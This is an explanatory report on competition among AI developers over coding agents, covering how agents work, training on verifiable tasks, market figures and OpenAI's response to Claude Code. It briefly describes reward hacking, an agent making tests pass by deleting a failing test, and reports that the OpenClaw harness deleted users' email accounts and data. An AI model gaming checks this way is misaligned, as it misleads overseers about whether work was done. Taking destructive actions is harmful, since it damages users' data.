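# Competition among AI developers over coding agents: how lagging firms respond and what it means for safety

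## What is a coding agent, and why do AI developers compete to sell one?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the files that make up a program), edits those files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a software task is done. A person sets the task in ordinary language and reviews the result. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with Codex, and Google, xAI and others now sell competing agents. These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They have competed hard over coding agents since 2025, and the firms that fell behind have reorganised teams, dropped projects, bought companies and cut prices to catch up. The same firms decide how long to test a new model before they sell it, so this competition also raises a question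 for AI safety.

Software that writes code existed before coding agents. GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub released as a preview in 2021, began as a code completion tool that suggests the next line or few lines as a programmer types, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Copilot has since gained an agent of its own. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, released in late 2022, write a whole block of code in answer to a question. The programmer copies it into an editor, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. With both completion and chat, a person has to run and check the code, whereas a coding agent does this itself.

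Chat products and agents differ in degree. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's records to count how often each of its products called an outside tool, for instance to run a command. In the week before June 11, 2026, Codex did so in 60.3% of turns and ChatGPT in 21.9%. People mostly asked Codex to do work, such as debugging or checking a change, while earlier research on chat found that nearly half of prompts asked for information or advice.

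### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly $50 complains about being charged for shipping. An engineer pastes the complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The agent searches the codebase for the word "shipping" and opens two of the files it finds, one that calculates the charge and one that holds the tests. A line in the first file makes shipping free if the total is greater than 50. The agent writes a short plan to change the comparison to "50 or more", add a test for an order of exactly $50, and run all the tests. It makes both changes and runs the tests. The new test passes, but an old one now fails. The old test checks that the code charges shipping on an order for $50 of goods with a $5 coupon, and the code no longer does.

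The agent reads the error message and finds that the code compares the price before discounts. The old test had been passing by luck. The agent changes the line to use the price after discounts, runs the tests again, and reports the change once they all pass. The engineer reads the change and merges it into the shared codebase. The engineer never mentioned coupons, and the agent learned that they mattered from the failing test. A completion tool that doesn't run code would have missed this.

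SWE-bench, a standard test of coding ability, consists of tasks much like this one. Each uses a real bug report from a real open-source codebase, and the project's own tests determine whether the fix works. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. The loop can also run for much longer than a small repair needs. The research group METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. In the figures Anthropic cites, that length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

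### Model and harness

A language model on its own takes in text and outputs text, so it cannot open a file. The harness is the software around the model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions. In the shipping example, the model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness checks whether the user allows that command, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another request.

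Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's Codex product, described the agent as having the same two parts in an interview for *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026). The parts can come from different makers. For example, OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, works with any model. The permissions it is given matter a great deal, as some users reported that it had deleted email accounts and other data.

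A test score therefore measures a model and harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* rate combinations of the two on three sets of tasks, and also record the tokens, cost and running time for each task. A lagging firm (a frontier developer whose coding agent trails the leader's in quality, revenue or use) may have a weaker model, a weaker harness or both, and the two problems need different fixes.

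### Work that a computer can check

Programming suits current training methods unusually well. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a developer gives a model a task with an automatic check, such as a test suite, and rewards the model when the check passes, so nobody has to read the attempts.

A common version works as follows. The model attempts the same task several times, say 16, and a computer runs the tests on every attempt. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. Each attempt then gets a weight, which is its own reward minus the average reward of the group:

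weight of attempt *i* = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*₁₆) / 16

If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each successful attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all 16 pass, or none do, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the current model solves only some of the time. Public code repositories are a ready source because they are full of old bugs, stored with their fixes and often with tests. Legal memos have no test suite, so developers have to pay experts to grade them or rely on another model to do it.

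Johnston and colleagues also call software a field where AI output is "comparatively easy to verify". It is hard to tell how much of the rise in SWE-bench scores comes from this kind of training, because models also grew and harnesses improved over the same two years.

The check is also imperfect. In the shipping example, the agent could have made the tests pass by deleting the one that failed. Passing a task's check by cheating instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. It is common enough that Artificial Analysis looks for it and gives zero to attempts that cheated but would otherwise have passed. Tests also don't measure whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. Anthropic treats that as a separate standard, and its staff did not fully agree on how well Claude's code met it. Many thought it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and roughly equal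 by the middle of 2026.

### Many tokens, and customers who pay for them

Developers charge businesses largely by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent uses many of them. At each step the harness sends the model everything so far (the task, the files, the test results) along with the newest output. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. Forty steps of 2,000 tokens come to 1.64 million, while a short chat might use a thousand. Developers discount the repeated tokens, which they can cache, so the bill rises more slowly than the number of tokens.

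Johnston and colleagues found in OpenAI's records that fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks before June 11, 2026 used Codex, yet it produced 16.5% of the tokens written for individual users. Among users in organisations, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. Part of that gap must come from who chooses to use an agent, since keen users would probably have used chat heavily too.

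Spending follows the same pattern. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and the filing included figures for the third quarter. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people on the Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. According to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, which works out to somewhat under $1,500 a month. This comparison overstates the usual difference between the two groups, because a typical Claude Code user must spend less than the top 5%.

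Billing by use, which charges customers for the tokens they use, brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese analysis of the filing, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). That share includes revenue from companies that build their own products on Claude, so it doesn't measure coding agents alone. Anthropic records the computing power used by people who chat for free as a sales and marketing expense.

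### The same agent in other offices

Programmers are a small part of the workforce, and AI developers hope to sell agents to the rest of it. "There's very little that is specific to coding," Sottiaux told Kahn about Codex. The argument is that code can operate other software. An agent that can write and run a short program can also clean up a spreadsheet or build a financial model from figures in a dozen documents, and the user doesn't need to see the program. Sottiaux said OpenAI would first have to "sandbox it properly", meaning confine the agent so that its mistakes cannot spread, and make it safe for people without technical training.

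Anthropic has pursued the same strategy. In January 2026 it released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and moves between applications without showing users the code. Rijo reports that, according to the filing, Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same point after its release. In September Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chat product.

The best evidence that the hope is realistic comes from inside OpenAI. The company reported that its legal, finance and recruiting departments had all come to use Codex as their main AI tool by around April 2026, and that almost 98% of its employees use it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, pointed out that all these numbers come from the company that sells the product. OpenAI's staff also have advantages that few other workers have, since they can use AI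 without limit and sit close to the people who build it. Johnston and colleagues warn that the company is not representative. Among outside customers, non-developers were the faster-growing group in the first half of 2026, though from a small base, and use remained more concentrated among programmers than at OpenAI.

### Faster AI research

Frontier developers build AI by writing software, so an agent that writes good code can speed up work on their next model. One way Anthropic tests this with every release is to give Claude a program that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the multiple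 depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it does not carry over to real training runs. The comparisons between models and with the researcher are more reliable.

Choosing what to try next has proved harder to hand over. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and showed various models only the work up to that point. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

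Some in the industry expect the process to end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also sees better coding as a step towards AI that improves itself, according to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. If they are right, a lead in coding agents is worth more than the sales it brings, because it also makes the leader's own researchers faster.

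### What the share of AI-written code measures

As evidence for this speed-up, developers most often cite the share of their own code that AI writes. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon both said that AI wrote all of their code (Fortune, 2026). Companies later gave figures for all their engineers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a conference talk that AI was writing 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives more detail on the method.

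| Developer | Date | Share written by AI | What the figure counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | before February 2025 | low single digits | code merged into the company's codebase | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | lines merged that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% | code contributions | Amplifying |
| OpenAI | spring 2026 | roughly 80% | spoken estimate | The Next Web |
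| Google | October 2024 | 25% | new code that AI generates and people review | The Decoder |
| Google | autumn 2025 | 50% | as above | The Decoder |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | as above | The Decoder |

These rows can't be used to rank the companies, because each counts something different. Even Anthropic's own figures depend on the definition. Its leaders had estimated 90% or more, while the measured share was just over 80%. The company explains that the higher estimate included scripts and experimental code that never reach its products. The measured share is also conservative, because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other software generates automatically. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to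 be probably false in any straightforward sense.

Even an accurate share would not show how much faster the work goes, because writing code takes up only part of an engineer's time. If it takes a fraction *f* of that time, and an agent makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast, a relation known as Amdahl's law. As an illustration, if *f* were 40%, an agent that wrote every line instantly would make the engineer about 1.7 times as fast, because review, meetings and deciding what to build would still take time. Anthropic met this limit in practice when human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

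AI also changes how much code people produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Some of the remainder is Claude's work that the system missed, or automatically generated files, but much of what Claude writes still seems to add to the code engineers were already producing. Anthropic gives the example of 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, presumably nobody would have made them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how long the work of OpenAI's Codex engineers would have taken without AI. It treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built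 something else.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 members of its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate such gains. Some Google employees dispute the picture given by their company's 75% figure. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff who joke that the company's AI is bad at coding and makes their work harder. The Decoder notes that some employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, may use Claude Code instead. Still, AI now produces most new code at all three companies, and this happened within about two years. It seems likely that AI has sped up AI research,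 at least at Anthropic, but it is uncertain by how much.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers describe how they handle their models' risks in two kinds of document. A system card, which Google calls a model card, reports a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also describes the method of the company's March 2026 staff survey. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions of all three covered the ability to speed up or automate AI research, so these companies had committed to monitoring the same skill they compete to sell.

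## Who has led the market, and how is the lead measured?

OpenAI led in AI coding in 2021, and Anthropic overtook it in 2024. Anthropic's lead grew quickly in early 2026, when sales of Claude Code rose sharply. OpenAI has narrowed the gap since July, and in November Google's agent matched Anthropic's on an independent test. In the latest revenue figures that cover both Anthropic and OpenAI, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still well ahead. The ranking depends on the measure, and many of the figures are outsiders' estimates or come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

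### From Copilot to Claude Code

In the summer of 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of its GPT-3 language model with extra training on public code from GitHub. (OpenAI's 2025 coding agent, also called Codex, is a different product.) In OpenAI's test of 164 short programming problems, Codex solved about 29% at the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. The leading product of those years was Copilot, which Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub built on Codex and began charging for in 2022.

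Anthropic's rise began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released in June 2024. Many programmers first used it in Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere that lets users choose between different companies' models. Switching takes a few clicks, so a better model can win users within days, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon became a favourite in Cursor. An update that October raised its score on a checked subset of SWE-bench from 33% to 49%. Cursor paid Anthropic for access to the model, so Anthropic had a strong coding business before it had a coding agent.

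The preview of Claude Code followed in February 2025 and the general release in May. OpenAI released its Codex agent between the two, in April, and it was poorly received. *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, recounts that viewers of the launch video dismissed it as a copy of Claude Code. In October users were still complaining that it worked badly on Windows and made editing files awkward.

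Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by November 2025, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the figure for Anthropic as a whole at $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion a year later. OpenAI's revenue was still more than twice as large at the end of 2025, mainly because of ChatGPT.

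### Claude Code's surge and slowdown

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue. The data firm TickerTrends has projected that figure forward using its own data. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports TickerTrends' estimates as over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June.

New customers were also moving toward Anthropic. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers buy. In early December 2025, OpenAI received about 60% of the money that Ramp customers buying AI tools for the first time spent on OpenAI and Anthropic. By March 2026, Anthropic received more than 73% of all spending by first-time buyers, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip*. These figures cover all kinds of AI tools and exclude existing customers, so they are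 better evidence of the market's direction than of any company's share.

Claude Code's growth then stalled. TickerTrends put its annualised revenue at $14.3 billion on July 6 and at almost the same level three weeks later. By August 10 it had reached $15.1 billion, up 5.2% in four weeks.

Huxiu thinks Claude Code had already won most of the programmers who were easy to win. Its existing customers do not seem to have been leaving. At more than 200 companies tracked by the firm Weave, the cost per Claude Code user more than doubled in the first half of 2026, yet the number of active users tripled. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding and Codex for 20%. Mowshowitz puts more weight on the models, arguing that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra was still unreleased in late August, so it can't explain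 the flat weeks in July, though it may have hurt Anthropic afterwards.

Growth in Anthropic's total revenue slowed too. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, then grew 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. The third-quarter figure is about $67 billion annualised, only slightly more than the annualised $65 billion that Anthropic had reportedly passed by the end of July. If both figures count revenue in the same way, Anthropic grew only slowly in August and September.

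### Codex catches up on users

At the start of 2026, Codex had about 600,000 weekly active users, meaning people who used it at least once in a week. OpenAI released a desktop app and a stronger model in February, and by early June the number had passed 5 million. About a fifth of these users were not developers.

It is unclear whether Codex has passed Claude Code by this measure, or when. The research firm Presenc AI estimated that Claude Code had 4.2 million weekly users in the first quarter and that Codex had fewer than 1 million. The Codex estimate looks too low for the quarter as a whole. OpenAI reported over 3 million users in early April, and according to Huxiu, Codex took about four weeks to grow from 2 million to 3 million. That would put it at 2 million in early March.

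Since July 2026, the Codex figures have also included users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks. OpenAI brought Codex into the ChatGPT app alongside it and began reporting their users together. The two had about 10 million weekly users on July 21. A month later, OpenAI's Sottiaux said that Codex had passed 20 million, but internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about that many users for the company's coding and work agents combined. Huxiu points out that the fair comparison for Anthropic would be Claude Code plus Claude Cowork.

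TickerTrends also estimates revenue for Codex. It put Claude Code's revenue at 2.4 times Codex's in early July and 1.7 times five weeks later. The Codex estimate is much weaker than the one for Claude Code because OpenAI has published no revenue figure for Codex. TickerTrends instead estimates OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumes that 45% of it comes from Codex, which gave a Codex estimate of $8.8 billion in August. With this method, the Codex estimate also rises when a company buys more ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

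The table gives the main figures for 2026. "Press report" marks a number that a news outlet or commentator gives without making clear whether the company published it.

| Date | Measure | Figure | Kind of figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | Annualised revenue, whole company | Anthropic about $9 billion, OpenAI over $20 billion | press report | Huxiu |
| January 2026 | Codex weekly users | about 0.6 million | press report | Huxiu |
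| First quarter | Claude Code weekly users | 4.2 million | estimate (Presenc AI) | Huxiu |
| February | Claude Code annualised revenue | over $2.5 billion | company statement | Huxiu |
| End of April | Claude Code annualised revenue | over $10 billion | estimate (TickerTrends) | Huxiu |
| Early June | Codex weekly users | over 5 million | company statement | Huxiu |
| June | Claude Code annualised revenue | over $14 billion | estimate (TickerTrends) | Huxiu |
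| Second quarter | Revenue in the quarter, whole company | Anthropic $11.6 billion, OpenAI $6.7 billion | leak | Huxiu |
| July 21 | Weekly users, Codex and ChatGPT Work | about 10 million | company statement | Huxiu |
| End of July | Annualised revenue, whole company | Anthropic over $65 billion, OpenAI over $40 billion | press report | Huxiu |
| August 10 | Annualised revenue | Claude Code $15.1 billion, Codex $8.8 billion | estimate (TickerTrends) | Huxiu |
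| August | Weekly users, Codex and ChatGPT Work | about 20 million | company statement and leak | Huxiu |
| Third quarter | Revenue in the quarter, whole company | Anthropic $16.8 billion | press report | Mowshowitz |

### Google draws level on a benchmark

Google had long trailed both companies in coding. It released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. On the Coding Agent Index, Neon scored 59 in Google's own harness, Antigravity, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58 in Claude Code. The agents differed far more in average cost per task, which was $6.86 for Neon, $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

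A one-point difference on this index means little. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the current version gives equal weight to three sets of 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and runs every task three times. If each task is treated as a simple pass or fail, the chance error in one agent's score is roughly two to three points, so Neon and the two Claude models are tied.

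Scores from different months can't be compared either, because Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a score of 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 59. Three weeks later, the two models scored 58 and 55. The scores fell because the current version of the index uses newer editions of two of the October tests, not because the agents had become worse at programming.

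The order within one edition is more informative. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Anthropic's best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, a score of 70 and OpenAI's best, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 67. Anthropic's best agent led Google's by three points in October, and the two were tied in November.

A different benchmark covers 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but called it bad at software engineering. They judged Neon a big improvement for Google but still overrated. The benchmark averages only about 19 tasks per field, so its results for any one field are uncertain.

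### Users, revenue and what counts as revenue

A tally of weekly users counts someone who tries an agent once the same as an engineer who runs it all day. If TickerTrends' figure of $8.8 billion a year is right and covers all 20 million people who use Codex or ChatGPT Work, each brings in an average of about $37 a month. Spending varies widely, since a heavy user of a coding agent can cost an employer over $1,000 a month. OpenAI can add light users quickly because hundreds of millions of people already have ChatGPT. No public data show how many of the new users are professional developers.

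Revenue from one product also leaves out part of a developer's coding business. Claude Code's estimated $15.1 billion in August was a little under a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Much of the rest comes from companies that build on Claude, including the makers of rival coding products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic is paid when a programmer uses Claude inside Cursor, but that revenue doesn't count towards Claude Code. Company-wide revenue includes it, but also includes a great deal unrelated to programming.

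Annualised revenue is also much higher than actual revenue when a company is growing fast. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports from the company's share filing that Anthropic ended 2025 with annualised revenue of $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. Both figures are correct, because the annualised one is based on the last weeks of the year, while the full-year total includes the months when Anthropic was much smaller.

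Anthropic and OpenAI also record revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic could record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, or revenue of $80. According to Huxiu, Anthropic counts some of its sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI treats such sales differently. This matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its S-1 filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Even so, the accounting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between $11.6 billion and $6.7 billion.

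Nolan also reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one or two of them switched suppliers, Anthropic's lead would shrink noticeably, even if no programmer had changed their mind about Claude.

### Tokens against dollars

Counts of tokens favour cheap models. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) shows this with April data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach models from many companies through one account. Customers there spent about $25 million a month on Claude Opus 4.6, more than on any other model, for 2.4 trillion tokens, or about $10 per million. They used more than twice as many tokens, 5.5 trillion, of MiMo-V2-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, but at about $1.50 per million these came to roughly $8 million, a third of the spending on Claude Opus 4.6.

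Google announced in December that Neon had processed 100 trillion tokens in its first 16 days through its API, the service that lets other software use the model. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) notes that this figure does not show revenue. At Neon's list prices, 100 trillion tokens would cost $300 million if the model read them all as new text, and $1.5 billion if it wrote them all. Coding agents mostly reread stored text, which is billed at a discount, so the true sum could be below $300 million.

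Measuring the lead by spending has the opposite bias, because it understates the use of cheap models. Tasks on the Coding Agent Index cost about half as much with Neon as with the two Claude models. If customers' tasks cost the same as the index's, equal spending on Google and Anthropic would mean Google's models were doing about twice as many tasks.

### What OpenRouter can and cannot show

On Sunday, November 29, 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google took 51.5% of the two companies' combined total, up more than ten percentage points from a week earlier, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). OpenRouter's head of insights said the main reason was Gemini's performance on complex coding, and that price mattered less.

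EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models passed Anthropic's on November 30. The figure covers one day's spending on one service, and the article stresses that it does not measure revenue across the industry. OpenRouter's fees suggest that it handles only a small part of the industry's spending. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July at $140 million, and Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its fee at 5% to 5.5% of what customers spend. If the fee is its only income, customers were spending $2.5 to $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of over $105 billion at the time.

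OpenRouter has grown since. An undated estimate in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* implies total spending of about $25 million a day, or $9 billion a year. By that estimate, customers spend $4.3 million a day with Anthropic directly and another $1.6 million on Claude through Amazon's cloud. If spending on Anthropic was near that level on November 29, Google's lead that day was less than $400,000. Anthropic's revenue from all sources averaged over $180 million a day in the third quarter.

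OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they choose the service because it makes changing models easy, often by editing one line of a program. Large companies tend to buy from a developer or a cloud provider under contract, and subscriptions to Claude Code or Codex do not pass through OpenRouter. Its data can therefore give an early sign that programmers prefer a new model, but they are a poor guide to any developer's share of the whole market.

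### Who counted the $34 billion?

News reports in November 2026 put companies' spending on AI coding at $34 billion for the year. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, traces the number to a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 people who decide on AI spending at US companies and combined their answers with its own count of the market. Menlo attributed $24.0 billion of the total, about 70%, to Claude Code and Codex together, up from about $1 billion in 2025.

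Menlo's report discloses that the firm invests in Anthropic. Its November 2025 survey also put Anthropic in the lead, with 54% of spending on coding, a result that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes as coming from "an interested party". The investment doesn't make Menlo's numbers wrong, and TickerTrends' estimates for Claude Code and Codex in August also add up to about $24 billion. But the match is limited support, because TickerTrends scaled one month's pace up to a year. Both products were much smaller in the spring, so their sales for all of 2026 should be below $24 billion unless they grew strongly in the autumn.

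Menlo's total also seems to leave out some large products, including GitHub Copilot and Google's agents. The $10.1 billion it assigns to independent companies such as Cursor, Cognition and Factory, together with its figures for Claude Code and Codex, already makes up the full $34 billion. Menlo may count the missing products under another heading. Yet GitHub Copilot still led in coding in a survey of large companies in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, and 65% of the companies said they preferred established suppliers where they had the choice. a16z is also a venture investor, with stakes in OpenAI and Cursor.

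Definitions matter even more for AI spending as a whole. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates that differ by up to a factor of 40. Menlo counted $37 billion for 2025, including only US companies' spending on generative AI, while the research firm Gartner forecast $1.48 trillion for all AI spending worldwide.

Google's position shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In Menlo's 2026 report, Google's share of company spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9%, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Rojas wrote about the report two days after Neon came out, so the report can hardly reflect the new model. Nine days later, Google was ahead of Anthropic on OpenRouter.

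## How did OpenAI respond when it fell behind?

OpenAI's best-known response to Claude Code came in March 2026, when an executive told staff to stop chasing "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers. Codex was already growing fast by then, and two less visible changes from 2025 probably helped it more. OpenAI trained its models on the kind of messy code programmers deal with at work, and it moved its agent from the cloud to the programmer's own computer.

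Much of the inside story comes from *How Codex Happened*, which Dan Shipper of the media company Every published in October 2026. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) summarises it in Chinese. Shipper interviewed six people who built or oversaw Codex, including Brockman and Sottiaux. Every also gets to test OpenAI's models before release. Shipper's account is well informed but gives OpenAI's side of the story.

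### Strong in contests, weak on real codebases

OpenAI began selling programmers access to its models in 2020, two years before it released ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026), ChatGPT's success then showed how large the consumer market could be. But The Information reported that OpenAI was working on new coding tools in response to Anthropic, and in late 2024 OpenAI made coding a company-wide goal.

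Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had neglected the "last mile of usability". Its models did very well in programming contests but had no exposure to a real company's code. A contest problem is fully specified and may take only a page of code to solve, whereas a company's codebase can have thousands of files and unwritten conventions, and a change in one place can break something far away. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at the kind of task it practises, so contest scores were a poor guide to how well it would work in such a codebase.

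OpenAI also had several teams working on coding agents at once. According to Brockman, it was unclear whether an agent should run in the terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), inside a code editor, or on its own computer in the cloud. The teams gradually merged. Some insiders thought the duplication was chaotic and wasteful, but Shipper considers it nearly unavoidable because each jump in what models could do required a different product. For example, autocomplete suits a model that can finish a line of code, but a model that can work for an hour needs a new kind of product.

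One of these efforts began as an internal tool. Sottiaux had spent most of his career building software for AI researchers, and in December 2024 he started work on an agent to speed up OpenAI's research. His team trained it on the company's codebase, and researchers used it every day. Sottiaux told Shipper that nobody had ever decided to give Codex its own line of models, though outsiders later credited OpenAI's leaders with foresight for doing so.

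### A cloud agent that suited OpenAI's own engineers

OpenAI released the Codex command-line tool, which runs in the terminal, in April 2025, but the Codex team had focused mainly on a cloud version. The team had built a terminal prototype, given up on it after a month, and then spent about seven weeks on the cloud version, which OpenAI released on May 16.

With Codex Cloud, a user described a task in ChatGPT, and the agent edited the code and ran the tests on a separate machine in the cloud. The agent could work alone for up to 30 minutes, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. The user could then press a button to open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it.

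Developers outside OpenAI admired the product, but few adopted it. They had to spend hours recreating their computer's software, permissions and settings in the cloud. They couldn't correct the agent partway through a task, and even a follow-up question started a new machine. Claude Code ran in users' terminals, where their files and tools already were, and they could interrupt it at any time.

OpenAI's engineers did not foresee the problem because they all work in the same standard setup, and Codex Cloud did well among them. Alexander Embiricos, then the product lead for Codex, adds that the models were not yet smart enough. Mia Glaese, a researcher on the team, regrets that the team built for the future instead of for the laptops where users were already working.

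The team's engineering manager then left for Cursor. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, which made a code editor with a built-in agent, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff in a deal reportedly worth $2.4 billion that included a licence to Windsurf's technology. A few days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company and took on most of the employees, so both deals strengthened competitors of OpenAI. Buying Windsurf would have given OpenAI an established editor and paying customers, but Codex began to recover within weeks without either.

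### Moving the agent to the laptop

Sottiaux took over Codex around this time. Ed Bayes, a designer on the team, remembers it as a backwater because ambitious designers at OpenAI wanted to work on ChatGPT. About two months after the cloud launch, Sottiaux turned the team towards an agent that runs on the user's own machine. The move was an example of how the company "changes direction on a dime", as a former employee wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI*.

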